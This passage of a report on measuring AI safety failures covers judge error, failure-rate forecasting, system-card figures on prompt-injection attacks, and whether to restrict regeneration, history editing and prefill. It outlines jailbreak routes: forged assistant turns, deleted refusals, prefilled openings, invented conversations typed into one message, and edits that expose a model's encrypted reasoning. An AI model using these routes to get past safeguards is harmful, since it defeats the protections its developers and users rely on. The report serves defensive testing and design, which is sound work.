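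The paper reports SABER's average error in predicting success at 1,000 attempts from 100 as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract but 1.25 in the introduction. The detailed results cover 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, and their errors average 1.66, so the abstract's figure is correct.

Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, so SABER tended to underestimate the risk, which the average doesn't show. The largest error was for random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted that attacks would succeed on 82.5% of requests and they succeeded on 88.6%. The Beta curve passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 cases, clearly failed in two, and was borderline in this one.

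All 12 success rates at 1,000 attempts were above 70%, so SABER's good record covers only models that fail often, not any that might meet a strict target. If no request succeeds in 100 attempts, the tester cannot fit α.

Some requests may also have a failure rate of exactly zero, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. Under the basic formula, every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues extend it so that a share π of requests never does, and the attack success rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts can't distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 samples, because the second will also show no failures 99% of the time. The two assumptions give similar predictions for 1,000 attempts and very different ones for a million.

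The methods break down in different ways:

| Method | What it estimates | When users adapt or prompts change | When some requests never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Failure rate in one context | The result covers only the tested context | The upper bound keeps falling but never reaches zero |
| Importance sampling | Failure rate in one context, including low rates | Each new context needs its own estimate | An estimate of zero may be right, or the less safe version may have missed the failures |
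| Tail forecasting | Highest failure rate among n prompts of one kind | The forecast is too low if users find worse kinds of prompt | No problem if at least ten prompts have measurable rates |
| SABER | Success rate over a set of requests after N attempts | A new attack or set of requests needs a new fit | The prediction is too high at large N without the extension |

Adaptive users are the most serious problem, and a better formula won't solve it. For example, a forecast based on FAR.AI's random combinations of tricks would have been useless for predicting its experienced tester's results. Developers need people or automated attackers to search for bad contexts, and can then use statistics to measure the contexts found.

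### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Every method here depends on a judge, and when failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can far outnumber the model's. Suppose a model fails once in a million samples and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. In a million samples, the judge will flag about 1,000 acceptable answers and perhaps one real failure. A tester who counts every flag as a failure will report a failure rate about 1,000 times too high.

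Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms doesn't help much, because their number typically varies by about 30 in either direction by chance, and the tester is looking for a single failure. The tester has to read the flagged answers, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. That is reasonable for an important test. A second judge model can shorten the list first, although the two judges may make the same mistakes.

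Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody reads the answers that the judge passes. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the upper bound after a clean run rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A judge that catches half of the failures therefore doubles the number of samples needed, to 6 million for a target of 1 in a million. To measure s, the tester can plant answers known to be harmful among the ordinary ones. The less safe version of the model made for importance sampling is a convenient source of harmful answers.

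Importance sampling doesn't reduce the effect of false alarms. In the worked example, a refusal has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 samples, that mistake adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true failure rate. The tester can easily find such mistakes by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights first. In tail forecasting, one harmless prompt that confuses the judge can get into the top ten and distort the forecast.

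SABER's results also show that the measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. For the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another, a gap almost six times SABER's average error.

A new judge can also change what counts as a failure. For its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic replaced the judge for single harmful requests with a newer model. The old judge tended to give extreme scores, while the new one also flagged moderate violations that might previously have passed. Anthropic therefore warns that scores for older models may differ from those it published. To compare models over time, a developer has to keep the old answers and score them again with the new judge.

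### A test protocol

Before testing a model against a target such as 1 failure in 10,000 samples, the developer should decide what counts as a failure, which judge to use, how many samples to draw and how many failures to allow. The developer should then test regenerating, editing and prefilling in separate runs, because a combined failure rate wouldn't show which feature caused the failures.

| Run | What the tester changes | What to compare it with |
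|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | Nothing; each sample is a new draw from the same context | The target |
| Edited history | Earlier turns, with the final request kept word for word | The same request with no history, and with a harmless history |
| Prefill | The opening of the reply, and of the reasoning if users can write that too | The same number of attempts without a prefill |

The regeneration run should use the product's default temperature and any other temperatures users can choose. It should also include ordinary rewordings of each request.

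The edited histories should include some with forged answers, some with deleted refusals and some in which the tester kept only the most helpful replies. Testing with a harmless history also matters, because Jordan found that even an unrelated factual question can change how often a model complies.

The prefill run should use many types of opening, including some the developer didn't use in training. It should also include harmless prefills, such as the start of a table or a piece of fiction, to check that the feature still works. If the product allows both editing and prefill, users will combine them, so a final run should test the combination.

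Each run has two stages, a broad search for bad contexts and then a careful measurement of the worst ones. If the tester draws 50 samples from each of 500 edited histories, a history with a 10% failure rate will produce at least one failure more than 99% of the time. A history with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will do so only about 5% of the time, although its rate is ten times the target. A developer with access to the parameters can use importance sampling in the search to find more of these low-rate histories. An automated attacker that can rewind after a refusal is also useful, because it searches as a determined user would.

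The second stage needs fresh samples because a context may look worst in the search partly by chance, and reusing the same samples would exaggerate its failure rate. Drawing 170,000 new samples from each of the five worst contexts would cost $8,500 per run, at one cent per sample.

The developer should repeat the tests with filters on and off. The result with filters on applies to the product, and comparing the two results shows how much the product depends on the filters. Developers sometimes release one model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so a failure rate for "the model" would be ambiguous.

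A useful published result would give the number of attempts, the temperature, the judge and its error rates, whether filters were on, and results for the worst requests as well as the average. For example, a developer might report that with only regeneration available, filters on and temperature 1, the worst of 200 contexts produced two confirmed failures in 100,000 fresh samples. Readers could then work out that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that context is about 1 in 16,000, and that a user who makes 100 attempts there has at most about a 0.6% chance of getting a failure. They could not work out either figure if the developer reported only that the model answered 99.9% of requests safely.

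### What system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports some of this, but mostly for a different kind of attack. For harmful requests from users, it gives the average share of safe responses to single messages across 16 policy areas and seven languages, which was 97.98% through the API and 99.17% with the Claude app's system prompt. Both rates are for the model without Anthropic's added filters. The margins of error are narrow, but they apply to the average and don't show how the model does on the worst request or what happens if a user regenerates.

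The card also reports tests of longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who escalates. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 responded safely to 99.05% of single risky messages sent through the API, but responded appropriately throughout only 58% of the longer conversations. The two tests use different scenarios and scoring, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The 58% figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, which suggests the test included only about 50 conversations. The simulated user also keeps talking rather than rewinding and editing, so the test is an imperfect guide to how the model handles users who do.

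Repeated attempts do appear in the card's results on prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider and not the user. One test used an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it either one attempt or 200. These are the success rates with the models' reasoning switched on:

| Model | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 1 attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
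|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 90.0% | 2.99% | 80.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 60.0% | 0.43% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 was three times as resistant as Opus 4.8 to a single attempt, but no more resistant to 200 attempts. On Sonnet 4.6, safeguards cut the success rate by three-quarters for one attempt, but by only a ninth for 200 attempts. A reader who saw only the single-attempt columns would overestimate both differences.

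Even Mythos Preview's perfect record can't confirm that it meets a target of 1 failure in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 200 clean attempts in one scenario rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. The rule is approximate here because the attacker changes its approach between attempts, but that bound is about 150 times the target rate.

A single case can also skew the results of a small test. In a test of models operating a graphical interface, safeguards seemed to raise the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 within 200 attempts from 50.0% to 57.1%. The test had only 14 cases, and Anthropic attributes the whole increase to one in which the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts with safeguards and never without them.

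The card's browser test comes closest to the kind of reporting needed for users' harmful requests. The card reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, both with and without safeguards. With reasoning on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the 129 scenarios. With safeguards, the figures were 0.5% and 3.9%. But professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

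In that test, a program checked whether each attack had worked, which avoids most of the problems with using a judge. Deciding automatically whether an answer gives real help with a weapon is much harder, which may be one reason the card has no repeated-attempt figures for harmful requests. But Anthropic already has a judge for those requests and samples answers to them. It could draw 100 answers to each request instead of one, have people check the flagged ones, and publish the same columns.

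## Deciding which features to restrict

A model may meet its failure target with some features and miss it with others. A company that can't retrain the model in time then has to decide whether to leave a feature open, cap its use, limit it to vetted users or remove it. Four questions help with the decision:

- How much does the feature raise the chance of a harmful answer, compared with what users could do without it?
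- What would ordinary users lose?
- Is there a safer way to give them the same thing?
- Can the company enforce the restriction?

The comparison in the first question is easy to overlook. Restricting a feature helps by no more than the gap between that feature and the attacker's next best method. The invented model has a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 with regenerating, 1 in 500 with history editing and 1 in 2 with prefill. If the company removes history editing but keeps prefill, it gains nothing, because an attacker will use prefill. If it removes only prefill, the attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts falls from near certainty to 18%. Removing history editing as well should lower it to 0.5%, but if users can type an invented conversation into a single message and get a failure rate of 1 in 530, the chance falls only to 17%.

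### Regenerating

Regenerating can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer, but people would badly miss the button. Without it, they could ask for another try in their next message, but the answer they disliked would stay in the context and might influence the new one.

Removing the regenerate button would do little to stop people from retrying, since anyone can paste the same message into a new chat. Blocking identical requests would also block programs that send them for legitimate reasons, such as choosing the best of five translations. Limiting the feature to vetted users would mean vetting everyone who needs to retry a frozen reply. A cap is the only restriction that makes sense, and it works best if it counts refusals and filter flags instead of clicks.

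Caps are harder to apply when users reach the model through another company's product. The developer sees one account that may represent thousands of people, and closing it would cut all of them off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a partial solution, introduced in October. Platforms can tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, and Anthropic can then restrict or ban only that customer. This relies on platforms to label requests honestly, and a banned customer can sign up with another platform.

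A company can also control the sampling settings that regenerating depends on. Anthropic says Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a developer changes the temperature or top-p from the default. Safety testers then need to measure only one combination of these settings, but developers lose the option of temperature zero, which would have removed most of the advantage of regenerating.

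Capping regenerations does little for a man who thinks his sister is poisoning him. Keeping the earlier answers visible might help a little, because he could see that the first three disagreed with him.

### Editing one's own messages

Users can reword a request in a new chat, but the edit button also lets them keep the rest of the conversation. Keeping it saves an attacker the most attempts when a harmful answer takes several steps.

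Most edits are innocent, and removing the edit button would hurt ordinary users a lot while barely affecting an attacker with a single request. Users would have to send a follow-up message instead, which leaves the refusal in the context. That could hurt a nurse who only wants to explain that she is checking a prescription. Vetting makes no more sense for editing than it does for regenerating.

A cap on how far back users can go in a conversation is more promising. The lock on older ChatGPT messages in spring 2026 was such a cap, but it didn't depend on any sign of misuse. A narrower version would leave editing open until a filter blocks something, and then stop the user from returning to an earlier point in that conversation. An honest user who set off a false alarm would have to start a new chat, which is a fairly small inconvenience, while an attacker would have to repeat all the earlier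 steps. A company could run an automated attacker with and without this restriction to see how much it helps.

### Editing the model's messages

Consumer apps generally don't let users rewrite the model's replies, and there is little reason to start. The decision is harder for programming interfaces, because developers usually store the conversation history themselves.

Forged answers make attacks more successful, but stopping users from writing or editing the model's turns may not prevent many attacks. In Miao and colleagues' tests, typing the invented conversation into one user message worked nearly as well on average as forging the model's turns. The difference varied between models, so a company has to measure it on its own models.

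Real conversations also suggest that persuasion is a bigger problem than forgery. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic analyzed Claude conversations that users had rated or filters had flagged. Users gradually wore down the model's limits far more often than the model produced unacceptable material in the early turns. But these conversations came from Anthropic's website and app, where users mostly can't forge the model's replies.

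A ban on editing conversation histories would stop developers from summarizing old turns, inserting reminders and deleting text when they need to. Anthropic, for example, gives instructions for removing secrets, personal data and text that an outsider has planted in a conversation. Vetting every developer who edits histories would be impractical because there are so many. A better approach is to find out which histories are genuine and treat the others with more suspicion.

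### Server-held and signed histories

Russinovich and Salem, who tested the Context Compliance Attack, propose two ways to protect a conversation. The company can keep the history on its own servers, so that the user sends only the new message. Or it can let the developer keep the history but sign it cryptographically so that any change can be detected.

They warn that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. Anthropic has since introduced two services that store them. One of these, Managed Agents, runs Claude as an autonomous agent and lets developers start a session with up to 50 events. According to Anthropic, these events can only be user messages or descriptions of the desired outcome, so a developer can't start with a reply that Claude never wrote.

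The other service, message threads, entered beta testing in November 2026. The server holds the conversation for five minutes after the last request and deletes it within an hour of its last use. This costs much less than permanent storage, but Anthropic offers it to make requests smaller and faster, and developers don't have to use it. A user who returns after the conversation is deleted must send the whole history again, and the server has no record to check it against.

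Storage can also conflict with privacy, because some customers don't want a provider to keep their data at all. But customers of Anthropic's strongest models already have to accept some storage, since Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and its successors, with exceptions only by express permission.

A signature avoids the need to store conversations. In one simple design, the server has a secret key k and calculates a short code after each exchange:

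tagᵢ = MAC(k, tagᵢ₋₁, messageᵢ, replyᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is the output of a function that nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The server returns a code with each reply, and the developer sends it back with the next request. The server recalculates the codes from the history it receives, and if anyone has changed a word, they won't match the ones sent back. Because each code also depends on the one before it, a user can't rearrange exchanges or splice in one from another conversation.

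To limit misuse without banning editing, the server could accept a history that lacks a valid signature but apply a stricter filter to the request, so a developer could still delete a customer's address. It could also count how often an account edits a conversation just after a refusal.

Developers who only want to shorten a conversation don't have to edit it themselves. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a beta feature that summarizes the conversation on the server and returns the summary in a signed block, which the developer sends in place of the old messages. A company that signed whole histories could allow legitimate summaries in the same way.

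Neither approach stops users from typing an invented conversation into their own message. A signature also stays valid when a user goes back to an earlier, genuine reply, because nothing up to that point has changed. To prevent this, the company would need to keep a record of later turns or prohibit branching.

### What preserved thinking protects

Anthropic's preserved thinking resembles a signed history but has a different purpose. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" and send these back with later requests so that the model can build on them. The server now checks whether the system instructions, the tools or any earlier messages have changed since Claude produced each block. If they have, the request fails by default on the accounts the check covers.

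Anthropic says the check is meant to hinder distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. The company explains that a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and the check makes this harder. On several models, including Fable 5.1, the check covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, it covers every account.

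Preserved thinking doesn't prove that the visible conversation is genuine. A developer who edits the conversation can have the server drop the affected thinking blocks, and the request then succeeds. An invented conversation contains no thinking blocks, so the server has nothing to check. The rules also allow a developer to append a turn written by another company's model, and Anthropic says Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid when this happens.

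| What the user does | Server-held history | Signed history | Preserved thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites one of the model's replies | Prevented | Detected | Causes an error, or succeeds without the later reasoning |
| Invents a whole conversation | Prevented | Detected | Allowed |
| Returns to an earlier genuine reply | Depends on the company's rules | Allowed | Allowed |
| Types an invented conversation into one message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

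Dropping the reasoning could even help an attacker. If Claude had noted in its reasoning that a user seemed to be planning a crime, an edited request would no longer include that note. Claude might infer the plan again from the visible text, but the user might have edited out the clues. A company that relied on preserved thinking for safety would need to test this case.

### How Anthropic removed prefill

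Anthropic used to recommend prefill. In its old guide, it told developers that "a little prefilling goes a long way", and that a few sentences could vastly improve Claude's performance when it wasn't doing what they wanted. It suggested using prefill to control formats, and prefilling a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in role during long stories.

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without prefill, so requests that ended with an unfinished assistant message returned an error. Structured outputs, the main replacement, had left beta only a week earlier. Anthropic's *Errors* page recommends using structured outputs or system prompt instructions instead. It also lists four other models that reject prefill: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Later Claude models reject it too.

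Older models kept the feature, so a developer's program didn't break until it switched to a newer one. Developers are losing the option to stay on older models as Anthropic retires them. It scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for November 30, 2026.

Anthropic may have removed prefill for safety, but its documentation doesn't settle the question. The system card for Opus 4.6 attributes the removal to "a change to our API", and in the next sentence calls prefill a significant avenue for misuse in earlier models, but Anthropic doesn't say that misuse was the reason. Neither the release notes nor the page on errors gives a reason. There may also have been technical reasons, since prefill fits awkwardly with models that reason before they answer.

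### The software that broke

Many of the programs that failed seem to have used prefill unintentionally, by sending a conversation in which the last message came from the model.

Developer jcbjoe reported that Pipecat, a framework for building voice assistants, crashed when Claude 4.6 models used tools. The AI bot in the forum software Discourse had worked with Claude 4.5, but a user reported in *Discourse AI* that they got the prefill error after moving to 4.6. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, Claude could work for several minutes and use up the customer's credits before the error appeared, according to *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum. The user who posted the report suspected that Antigravity was adding an unfinished assistant message to the history. Another user was still getting the error in June and complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that more than 70%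 of requests failed.

The usual fix was to add a message at the end of the conversation. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) says its framework for AI agents now adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with the model's. LiveKit, a voice framework, added a blank message.

This repair turns the unfinished text into a completed earlier turn, and the model starts a new reply, which it can open with a refusal. That removes the main danger of prefill, but users who wanted the model to continue from an exact word lose that ability. Users can still forge a full turn, and Opus 4.6 remained somewhat vulnerable to this.

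The removal also caused confusion. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, a customer of the data company Databricks, reported getting the error with Opus 4.7 and assumed that Databricks was responsible. A Databricks employee agreed and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic. That would have produced the same error, because Anthropic lists Opus 4.7 among the models that reject prefill. The customer had written a small program that deleted the final assistant message from every request. This stopped the errors but, as cormierjohn acknowledged, silently worsened the results of any software that needed prefill.

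### Four options for prefill

Prefill has by far the strongest case for restriction. It can raise a harmful request's success rate from almost zero to half or more, and many ordinary users want it only to get a fixed format, which structured outputs handle well. It is also easy to restrict on a hosted model, because the server can check whether the last message is an unfinished reply. Restriction most hurts users who want a particular voice or want to resume an interrupted answer exactly where it stopped.

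Leaving prefill available is reasonable if the model meets its target against many kinds of prefilled openings, including ones it never saw in training. No model in Struppek and colleagues' detailed results came close to this. Qi and colleagues got much better results with recovery training, but they tried it on only one small model.

Limiting the length of prefills would do little, since the first five tokens had most of the effect in Qi and colleagues' tests. A company could instead allow only a short list of harmless openings, such as a brace or the first line of a table. The company would still need to test these openings, because a user can ask for dangerous instructions formatted as a table.

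A more flexible cap would reject any prefilled opening o that the model is unlikely to write by itself. The server can calculate that probability, P(o | x), and the failure rate after the opening is at most p / P(o | x), where p is the ordinary failure rate. If the server rejected openings with a probability below 1% and the ordinary failure rate were 1 in a million, the failure rate with an accepted prefill would be at most 1 in 10,000. This would exclude the most dangerous openings, which a safe model almost never writes, but also many unusual, harmless ones. The server would also have to let a reasoning model finish thinking before it could check the opening of the answer.

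Vetted access would suit researchers and a few companies with special needs. Anthropic already verifies organizations before giving them Mythos 5.2, so a similar process could cover prefill. But it hasn't offered prefill through vetted access so far, and it says the restricted-access Mythos 5 rejects prefill, as Fable 5 does.

Removing prefill is the best default for a powerful hosted model that often fails when prefill is used. The company should still test the model with prefill after removing the feature, because ordinary users could not notice a regression like the one Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5.

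### What other companies allow

Other companies have made different choices. DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Groq and Huawei Cloud all have documentation that explains how to use prefill.

The best choice for developers who release their model's weights may differ from Anthropic's, partly because they can't enforce a restriction on people who run the model themselves. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, for example, and prefill its answers on their own machine. If DeepSeek removed prefill from its interface, it would inconvenience its customers without stopping a determined user. DeepSeek could still protect its customers' users by filtering the answers.

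The interfaces are more alike in how they handle earlier turns. DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let developers choose what history to send, and Anthropic accepts earlier assistant messages from developers even on models that reject prefill.

Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT's branching feature makes it easy to explore several continuations of one conversation, while Gemini regenerates only the latest reply.

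### Objections to restrictions

The most immediate objection to restricting a feature is that it creates work for developers. A company can break thousands of programs by changing one line of code, and the work adds up over several small changes. For example, a developer who replaced prefill by forcing Claude to call a tool would have had to change the program again for Opus 5.5, which rejects forced tool calls as well.

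How a company introduces a restriction greatly affects how much it disrupts developers. Anthropic applied preserved thinking to new accounts first, offered replacements for common edits, and let developers drop the reasoning while they updated their software, though it warns that dropping the reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens a model produces. This was gentler than removing prefill from a new model a week after prefill's main replacement left beta. A company could also send warnings for a few months before it starts returning errors.

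A stronger objection is that restrictions take tools away from safety researchers. Anthropic's automated auditor can prefill replies, rewind conversations and retry turns, and it could still prefill Opus 4.6 after the public lost that ability. Outside researchers can't run the same tests through the public interface. Removing prefill would also rule out the version of importance sampling that Angell and colleagues suggest might one day work without a model's parameters. Outsiders would then have to rely more on the company's figures.

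The loss is smaller for some kinds of research. Anthropic says prefill added only modest value for its auditor, mainly in getting the model to describe itself. The auditor now relies more on forged full turns, which outsiders can still use. Researchers can also apply to a program for continued access to retired Claude models. But they can't answer questions about new models by testing old ones, so companies should offer prefill on current models to approved researchers. Companies shouldn't be able to refuse a researcher merely because they expect criticism, which is a good reason to have an outside body help choose who gets access.

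The remaining objection is that users will move to open-weight models, where they can regenerate, edit and prefill as they like. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into such models, but that seems unlikely to work well. A model on the user's own computer would have to sign its replies there, so the user could obtain the signing key. The user could also train the model to ignore the check.

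As with failure targets, a company should compare its model with the best open-weight models, task by task, and restrict features only where its model adds a danger that those models don't already pose. As open-weight models improve, some restrictions will no longer prevent enough harm to justify the inconvenience to ordinary users.

### Recommendations

These recommendations assume that the company has already measured failure rates with each feature on and off.

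| Feature | Deployment | Recommendation | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating | Consumer app | Leave open and cap refusals and filter flags per account | Most successful attackers stay below the cap, which would call for a lower failure rate or a better filter |
| Regenerating | Programming interface | Leave open and apply the cap to each end customer where possible | Platforms often label their customers falsely, which would call for caps on whole platforms |
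| Editing one's own messages | Consumer app | Leave open, but prevent rewinding past a filter block | An automated attacker does equally well with and without the lock |
| Editing one's own messages | Programming interface | Leave open and count edits that follow refusals, where the server can detect them | Such edits turn out to be mostly innocent corrections |
| Editing the model's messages | Consumer app | Allow changes to drafts only | The model fails no more often with forged histories than with harmless ones |
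| Editing the model's messages | Programming interface | Leave open, with stricter filters for unsigned histories on the most dangerous topics | Typing the same conversation into one message works just as well, which would make signatures a poor investment |
| Prefill | Consumer app | Don't offer it | The model meets its target with many unfamiliar openings, and users show a real need |
| Prefill | Programming interface for a powerful closed model | Remove it, or allow only tested openings | The model meets its target with many unfamiliar openings |
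| Prefill | Vetted researchers | Offer it on current models and keep records of its use | Researchers' accounts leak, or another method gives them equally good measurements |
| Prefill | Hosted open-weight model | Leave open and filter the answers | The host's version can do dangerous things that the downloadable one can't |
| All four | Open-weight model run by the user | Don't rely on restrictions; test with every feature before releasing the weights | A safeguard survives determined attempts to train it away |
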